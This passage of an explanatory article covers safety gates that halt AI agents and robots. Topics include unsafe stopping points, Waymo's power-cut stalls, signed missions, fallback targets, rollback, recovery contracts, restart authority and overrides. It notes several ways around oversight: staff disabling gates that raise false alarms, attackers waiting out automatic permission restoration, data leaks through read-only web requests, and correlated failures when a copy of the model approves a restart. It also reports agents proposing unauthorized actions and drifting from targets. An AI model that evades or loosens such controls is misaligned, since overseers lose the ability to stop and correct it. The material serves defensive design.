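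Strict checks can also hinder a company's own staff. During the 2025 outages, Cloudflare's security systems kept engineers from the tools they needed for repairs. In response, Cloudflare set up backup access to 18 important services and practised using it with more than 200 employees. Backup access makes the next repair faster but also gives an intruder more ways in.

Suppose a gate catches 90% of violations, but its false halts lead people to turn it off for a quarter of their sessions. If those sessions are as risky as the rest, it catches 67.5% of violations overall. A gate with fewer false halts that catches 80% and stays on in every session would catch more. None of Anthropic's figures show how many more people bypass a check when its false-block rate rises, and some people may use the bypass mode in an isolated test system where little can go wrong. A company can measure the effect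 of false halts on bypassing for its own agents by recording how often people override or disable each rule and how often its halts were correct.

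## When is stopping itself dangerous, and what can be done instead?

Most of the false halts in the previous section delay the job, because somebody has to review the case and restart it. This is true only if the agent can wait in a safe state, and some tasks have stretches where no safe state is available.

### Tasks with no safe place to stop

The invoice assistant is usually in a safe state between two payments, but a robot arm holding a heavy crate above a workbench isn't in one. If a halt cuts power to the gripper, the crate may fall. If the arm freezes instead, the crate hangs over the bench and nobody can safely work there. The robot has to keep moving for a few seconds to reach the nearest safe state, with the crate on the floor.

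Similarly, a car can stand still safely in a parking space but not in the middle lane of a motorway. Self-driving car engineers use the term *minimal risk condition* for the stable stop that a car should reach when it cannot continue its trip. Reaching it may require changing lanes and driving on for several hundred metres.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can also leave software only partly usable. Suppose an agent is converting 100,000 customer addresses to a new format. The old ordering program reads only the old format, and its replacement reads only the new one. If a gate halts the agent after 60,000 addresses, the new program can read only those 60,000, and the old program can read only the other 40,000. The agent has broken no rule, but the company can't serve all its customers with either program.

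The company could have avoided this by having the agent write converted copies and keep the originals until the end. The old program would then work throughout, and a halt would leave only some unused copies. For a small job, a database transaction has the same effect, because the database applies either all the changes or none. Whether a halt is safe therefore depends on the task's design as well as on the gate.

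Where no such design is possible, the company can mark the points where the agent may stop and, after an alarm, let it continue to the next one. The company would then be relying on an agent it has just found reason to doubt, so it should decide those last steps in advance rather than leave them to the language model.

### Waymo's cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at dark intersections with their hazard lights flashing, and traffic backed up around them. The cars had the same problem as a gate that is waiting for an answer, although they are not language-model agents.

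Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car sometimes sends Waymo's staff a request to confirm its decision. The power cut caused a surge of these requests, and some cars waited so long for a reply that they added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

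Each request for confirmation was cautious on its own, but the cars sent them at the same time. Suppose 500 cars each need one confirmation, and ten employees can each answer one request per minute. If the requests are spread evenly over an hour, the employees can keep up. If they all arrive within ten minutes, the employees answer only 100 by then, and the last of the other 400 cars waits another 40 minutes. A company that runs many agents could face the same queue if a shared service fails and every agent asks for help.

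Waymo announced a software update that would tell its cars about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. The update reduces stops by letting the cars decide more often without a person confirming the decision. Whether it makes the streets safer depends on how often those confirmations had prevented a mistake.

### A short list of emergency actions

A robot's designers can also decide in advance what it may do after a fault. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes a gate that refuses ordinary actions when any fault occurs but still allows a few emergency actions.

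An operator signs a mission that lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and places, and an expiry time. In one example, a hospital robot is delivering a package of medicine to Nurse Station 101 when its camera picks up a notice that the station is closed and that deliveries should go to Station 103. The language model may propose the new destination, but a gate that checks proposals against the signed mission rejects it. The robot can then stop, ask the operator, or wait for a newly signed mission. A separate gate checks physical safety, and the robot takes an action only if both gates allow it.

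The mission gate also refuses to act if a signature is invalid, a value is missing, its information about the robot is out of date or its own software produces an error. Chepuri and Srivastava warn against the common shortcut of letting the robot carry out the model's original command when the gate crashes.

The emergency actions could include stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a person for help. A separate policy sets narrow conditions for when the robot may use each one, because releasing the grip helps if the robot is crushing somebody's hand but not if it is holding a crate above them.

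In 240 trials with two language models, the models proposed 109 actions outside the signed mission, and the gate rejected them all. It also rejected 11 unauthorized actions that the researchers had written, and accepted all seven permitted actions in the same test. By Şenol's formula, a gate that accepts all seven could still wrongly block 35% of permitted actions. The researchers tested the gate on descriptions of actions, without a robot or a simulator, and they report no test of the emergency actions.

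Such actions can go wrong when the policy omits a condition. An early version mistakenly let the robot return to its base without requiring that its battery be low, so the gate accepted a return that the policy was meant to forbid. After the researchers added the condition, the gate rejected the same action. A badly written emergency rule could likewise let a robot abandon its task whenever the model proposed it.

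### Keeping the last accepted setting

Some processes need an instruction at every moment. A distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture by boiling it, always needs purity targets for its products. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, let a language model choose these targets for a simulated column every five minutes. Ordinary controllers then adjusted the column to meet them.

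Before the column receives new targets, a gate copies the column's current state into a second simulation and runs it forward for 30 minutes with those targets. If the result breaks any of nine limits, or if the simulation fails, the gate blocks the new targets and keeps the last ones it accepted. The gate therefore fails closed while the column keeps running.

Rosenthal ran the gated agent 200 times under four operating conditions. The gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals:

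| Effect of the block | Number |
|---|---|
| Corrected a proposal that departed from the required purity | 318 |
| Replaced the correct targets with the same targets | 221 |
| Ended the run because there was no earlier target to keep | 51 |

Of the 590 blocks, 534 had the same cause. The required purity of one product was 99%, and the gate's upper limit was also 99%. The controllers tended to settle up to 0.06 percentage points above the target, which was enough to exceed the limit. Under one operating condition, the gate rejected the correct target at the start of all 50 runs. It had no earlier target to fall back on, so the runs ended. A real column would need a default target for this case.

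The gate was more useful when the agent went wrong. In another condition, a disturbance pushed the column off its target, and the agent adopted the disturbed values as its new targets in 6 of 10 runs without the gate. Rosenthal measured error by how far the products were from the required purity and for how long. The median error over an hour was 6.40 without the gate and 0.49 with it. A conventional controller with fixed targets had an error of about 0.38 across a wider range of conditions.

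The gate limited the damage but did not return the column to its required values. Suppose the agent lowers a 99% purity target to 98% and then to 97.5%, and the gate accepts both changes because neither breaks a limit within 30 minutes. When the agent proposes 96%, the gate blocks it and holds the column at the last accepted setting, 97.5%, which has already drifted from the original target. None of the runs that Rosenthal checked returned to within 0.001 of the required values during the hour. In a few earlier runs, the gate blocked the agent's attempts to return to those values because the change would have been too abrupt for the column.

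A fixed fallback approved by an engineer would not drift in this way, but it would have to be within the gate's limits. Rosenthal recommends setting the target slightly below the limit, but he has not yet tested this. After he added one clarifying instruction to the agent's prompt, the agent kept to the required purity in all ten runs. His results come from one simulated column and mainly from one language model.

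### Stopping a robot that is already moving

A gate that only checks proposed actions cannot intervene once an action begins. Qin and colleagues' control layer therefore monitors the robot while it works. If something goes wrong, the layer can let the robot continue, pause it, stop it, return it to an earlier safe state or hand control to a person.

In their example, a robot fetches an object from a shared workspace. The layer permits the grasp but reduces its speed and force because people are nearby. When someone enters the robot's zone, the layer pauses the robot and requests human supervision, and the robot resumes after the person leaves. If the robot's grip becomes unstable, a recovery routine repositions the object. For a fragile object, they suggest pausing immediately and asking a person to confirm the next step.

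Qin and colleagues compared this design with others over 1,000 simulated trials per method:

| | Acting without checks | Checks before actions only | Full control layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized actions blocked | 0% | 60–96% | 96.2% |
| Violations detected during an action | 0% | 0% | 61.3% |
| Successful recoveries | 33% | 32–46% | 90.7% |
| Successful rollbacks to an earlier state | 0% | 0% | 53.3% |

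The detection rate mostly reflects an assumption, because the researchers set the probability that the simulated monitor would notice a violation, which averaged 60%. The monitor noticed only 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close, because three of the four simulated environments ignored that signal by design. The rollback rate also depends on chosen probabilities of 88% to 92% per attempt, and some actions, such as inspecting an area, have no earlier state to restore. Recovery and rollback on a real robot could be better or worse.

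Qin and colleagues acknowledge that halting the robot whenever the control layer crashes "may itself cause failures in time-critical operations". Their experiments do not include such a crash. They recommend backup components and a separate program that monitors the control layer. Reactions that must happen within a millisecond, such as avoiding a collision, should run in the robot's own controller or hardware, so that they can continue when the language model and its gate have stopped.

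### Read-only mode and fewer permissions

An agent that works only with software has more ways to carry on safely. In read-only mode, the gate allows tool calls that look something up and blocks those that change anything. If the register of disputed invoices is offline, the invoice assistant could still read new invoices and prepare payments for later.

An agent can leak data even when it is only reading. When it opens a web page, it sends a request to somebody else's server, and the requested address can contain a salary or a password. A read-only mode meant to prevent leaks must therefore restrict which sites the agent can visit as well as what it can change.

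The company can also keep a function running with lower limits. It might lower the assistant's payment limit from €5,000 to €500 until somebody has investigated an alarm. Forty payments of €500 still add up to €20,000, so the assistant also needs a limit on the total. Reducing speed and force in the robot example works the same way, since the robot can still finish its task but moves with less energy if it makes a mistake.

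These modes work only if the gate enforces them, not just the prompt, and somebody has tested them.

### Asking a person

Human approval lets an unusual action go ahead without giving the agent general permission for it. The company has to decide what the agent does if nobody answers. A payment can usually wait, but a self-driving car should pull over after a short time. The person approving the action also needs enough information to judge it. If a payment was stopped because the supplier's account number had changed, the approval request should say so.

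Chepuri and Srivastava match the number of approvals to the risk. Driving along a public corridor might need approval from one operator, and entering a restricted area might also need a supervisor's. For handling hazardous material or switching off a safety device, they propose requiring signatures from a set number of people in a larger group, such as three out of five. The language model cannot reduce the number by describing the action differently, because the gate itself assigns the risk.

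In Qin and colleagues' simulation, the approval step blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval. They generated the approvals at random, so this result confirms that the mechanism works but doesn't test people's judgment. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests that people's judgment may be weaker than the mechanism.

### Undoing completed steps

If a task cannot safely stop in the middle, the system may be able to go back to the beginning. For each step, the developer defines another step that reverses or compensates for it. After a halt, the system carries these out in reverse order. If the invoice assistant has reserved €800 in the budget and then marked an invoice as paid, it can remove the mark and then release the money.

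Some steps cannot be fully undone. The company can send a correction after a mistaken email, but the supplier has already read the first one. Getting a payment back depends on the recipient. Putting these steps last helps because most halts then occur while the company can still reverse everything.

Any reversal can also fail. If each of five steps independently has a 90% chance of being undone correctly, there is a 59% chance (0.9^5) that all five will be. The system should record each successful reversal so that a retry doesn't release the same €800 twice.

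The gate must also permit the reversals. SoundGate blocks every action from a cancelled run, which would include that run's own refunds. The company would have to carry out the reversals as a separate task, with permission only to undo the recorded steps.

### Rules that allow time to recover

Not every broken rule needs the same response. *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, a framework introduced in 2026, divides an agent's rules into hard rules, which allow no violations, and soft rules, which allow a violation if the agent corrects it within a fixed number of turns. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the framework's full definitions.

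For the invoice assistant, "never pay a supplier whose invoice is in dispute" would be a hard rule, because the money may be gone before anyone can correct the mistake. "Include the invoice number in every email" could be a soft rule, because the assistant can send the number in its next message. Each soft rule can have a corrective action attached.

The definition uses three numbers. The first, p, is the minimum probability that the agent meets each of the two requirements below. The second, δ, is the tolerated shortfall in following soft rules, and k is the number of turns allowed for recovery. At each turn t, C_soft(t) is the fraction of soft rules that the agent is following. The contract then requires:

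- with probability at least p, the agent breaks no hard rule during the whole session;
- with probability at least p, whenever C_soft(t) < 1 − δ, the fraction returns to at least 1 − δ within k turns and before the session ends.

Suppose there are ten soft rules, δ is 0.1 and k is 3. The assistant may break one rule indefinitely, because 90% compliance is within the tolerance. If it breaks two rules at turn 12, compliance falls to 80% and must return to at least 90% by turn 15.

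Both requirements are weaker than they may look. With p = 0.99, an agent can satisfy the contract and still break a hard rule in one session out of a hundred. To rule out such violations, the company needs a gate that blocks the action. The recovery requirement limits how long each lapse lasts but not how many occur. With k = 3, an agent could repeatedly spend three turns outside the tolerance and one within it, which would satisfy the requirement even though 75% of its turns were lapses.

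The framework therefore also measures drift. Its score combines the shortfall in following the rules with the change in the agent's actions since a reference session:

D = 0.6 × (1 − average compliance) + 0.4 × (Jensen–Shannon divergence)

If the assistant's weighted compliance is 90% and its mix of tools has changed by 0.05 bits, as in the earlier example, the score is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, out of a maximum of 1.

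A simple model shows how recovery can keep drift within bounds. Suppose the score rises by α every turn and corrective actions remove a fraction γ of whatever drift has built up. The score stops rising when the two effects are equal:

α = γD, so D = α/γ

With α = 0.02 and γ = 0.1, drift levels off at 0.2. If recovery removes only 4% per turn (γ = 0.04), it levels off at 0.5. If γ is no larger than α, the score can rise to its maximum, so the model gives no useful bound. The calculation assumes constant rates, which would not hold for an agent that a hidden instruction has just taken over.

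### Should a system ever relax its own limits?

Automatic recovery is compatible with RiskGate's rule that a controller may tighten an agent's limits but never loosen them, if recovery changes only the agent's behaviour. For example, when the assistant sends a missing invoice number, the rule about invoice numbers stays the same. A system would break RiskGate's rule if it responded to repeated violations by raising δ from 0.1 to 0.2.

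Restoring permissions is a harder case. Suppose an alarm reduces the assistant's payment limit to €500, and the system restores the €5,000 limit after an hour without further alarms. An attacker who knows this only has to wait an hour. Under RiskGate's rule, the limit would stay at €500 until a person or a slower review process raised it. This makes false alarms more disruptive, because each one leaves the agent restricted until somebody acts.

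A system can also become more permissive without changing any limit. In Rosenthal's experiment, the gate's nine limits stayed the same, but each time it accepted a poor target, its fallback setting moved a little further from the required purity. To prevent automatic loosening, a company must therefore protect its fallback settings and baselines as well as its limits.

### Who may restart a halted agent?

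The agent should not decide on its own restart, because whatever caused the halt may also affect that decision. The right person and the necessary evidence depend on why the agent stopped:

| Reason for the halt | Evidence needed | Who can authorize the restart |
|---|---|---|
| A check could not run | The service works again, and the held action passes a new check | Software, under the same limits as before |
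| The configuration did not match | Somebody has reviewed the change and restored or approved a version | The person who approves the agent's specification |
| The agent broke a serious rule | The company knows the cause and which actions took effect | The agent's owner and a second person |
| Behaviour drifted | A sample of recent work meets the required standard | The agent's owner |

An automatic restart in the first row does not loosen the agent's limits, because it restores ones that someone had already approved. If the same check keeps failing, a person should take over, as *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* proposes for persistent halts.

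A second AI agent can help examine the evidence, but its judgment may not be independent. In 18,000 trials in which one agent handed work to another, Bhardwaj and colleagues found that when at least one of two copies of the same model failed, both failed 90% of the time. Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced this link, and choosing one from another company made no significant further difference. The trials did not involve decisions about restarting, but they give a reason not to let a copy of the halted model approve the restart.

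Before an agent restarts, somebody has to compare its records with what actually happened. If the invoice assistant logged thirteen of forty payments before stopping, the bank may have carried out fourteen. Restarting from the log alone would then pay one supplier twice. The goal-drift experiments suggest that discarding the old conversation may also be safer.

Restoring a backup creates another risk. Chepuri and Srivastava's gate keeps a list of the robot's completed and cancelled missions and blocks them from running again. If a technician restores last night's copy of that list after a crash, the gate could allow a mission that the operator cancelled this morning. They recommend a counter that can only go up, or a trusted copy on another computer, so that the gate can detect an outdated list.

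The company can restore operations in stages. The assistant could spend its first hour preparing payments without sending them, and then make small payments under supervision. This limits the loss if the diagnosis was wrong.

### Limiting emergency overrides

Sometimes a person needs to override a gate before anyone has found the fault. A hospital may need a robot to deliver a drug immediately, even though the robot's gate can't reach the server that stores approvals. A general switch for turning the gate off would let the delivery go ahead, but control of that switch would also be the most valuable thing an intruder could steal.

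Chepuri and Srivastava's rules for high-risk approvals could limit overrides. Each approval applies to one action in one mission, under particular circumstances. It expires, and a counter prevents reuse. A supervisor can therefore let the robot into one locked room without giving it access to the others. If the rules require three signatures, an intruder with two stolen signing keys cannot create a valid approval.

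The gate also records every decision in a chain of hashes, as *KYA* does, and regularly signs the latest hash or stores it elsewhere. The record cannot prevent a bad override, but someone can use it to review each override the next day. If staff use the same override every week, a rule is probably wrong and needs correcting.

These protections depend on signatures and records that may be unavailable in an emergency. A hospital would also need a method that works without the network, and the best one may be to carry the drug by hand.

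### What the EU AI Act and NIST require

Articles 14 and 15 of the EU's AI Act apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems for certain uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and certain safety-related products. The invoice assistant would probably not qualify as high-risk.

Under Article 14, which covers human oversight, the people responsible must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that "allows the system to come to a halt in a safe state". A button that freezes the arm with the crate in the air would arguably fall short. The provider has to work out what the safe state is and make sure the system can reach it.

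Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies". Providers may achieve this through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans". The article does not specify whether a system should block, continue with fewer functions or switch to a backup after a fault.

Qin and colleagues match the forced stop and human takeover in their control layer to Article 14, and its monitoring and recovery to Article 15. They say compliance also depends on good policies and on testing the system where it is used. Their claim about which robots the Act covers is less reliable, because they place autonomous systems in physical environments in the first category of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. That category concerns biometrics.

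NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, includes "Fail in Known State" (SC-24). The organization chooses which component failures the control covers, what state the system must enter when they occur, and what information it must preserve. For the invoice assistant, the failure could be an unreachable dispute register, and the known state could be "no payments, email still working". The preserved information could be the list of payments already sent, which the company needs to restart without paying anybody twice.

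A known state is not necessarily safe, because an organization could meet the control's wording by choosing "all doors locked". Another control in the catalogue, "Safe Mode" (CP-12), covers operation with reduced function, and the organization defines what triggers the mode and which restrictions apply. Under both controls, the organization has to decide what is safe for each task before the first fault occurs.
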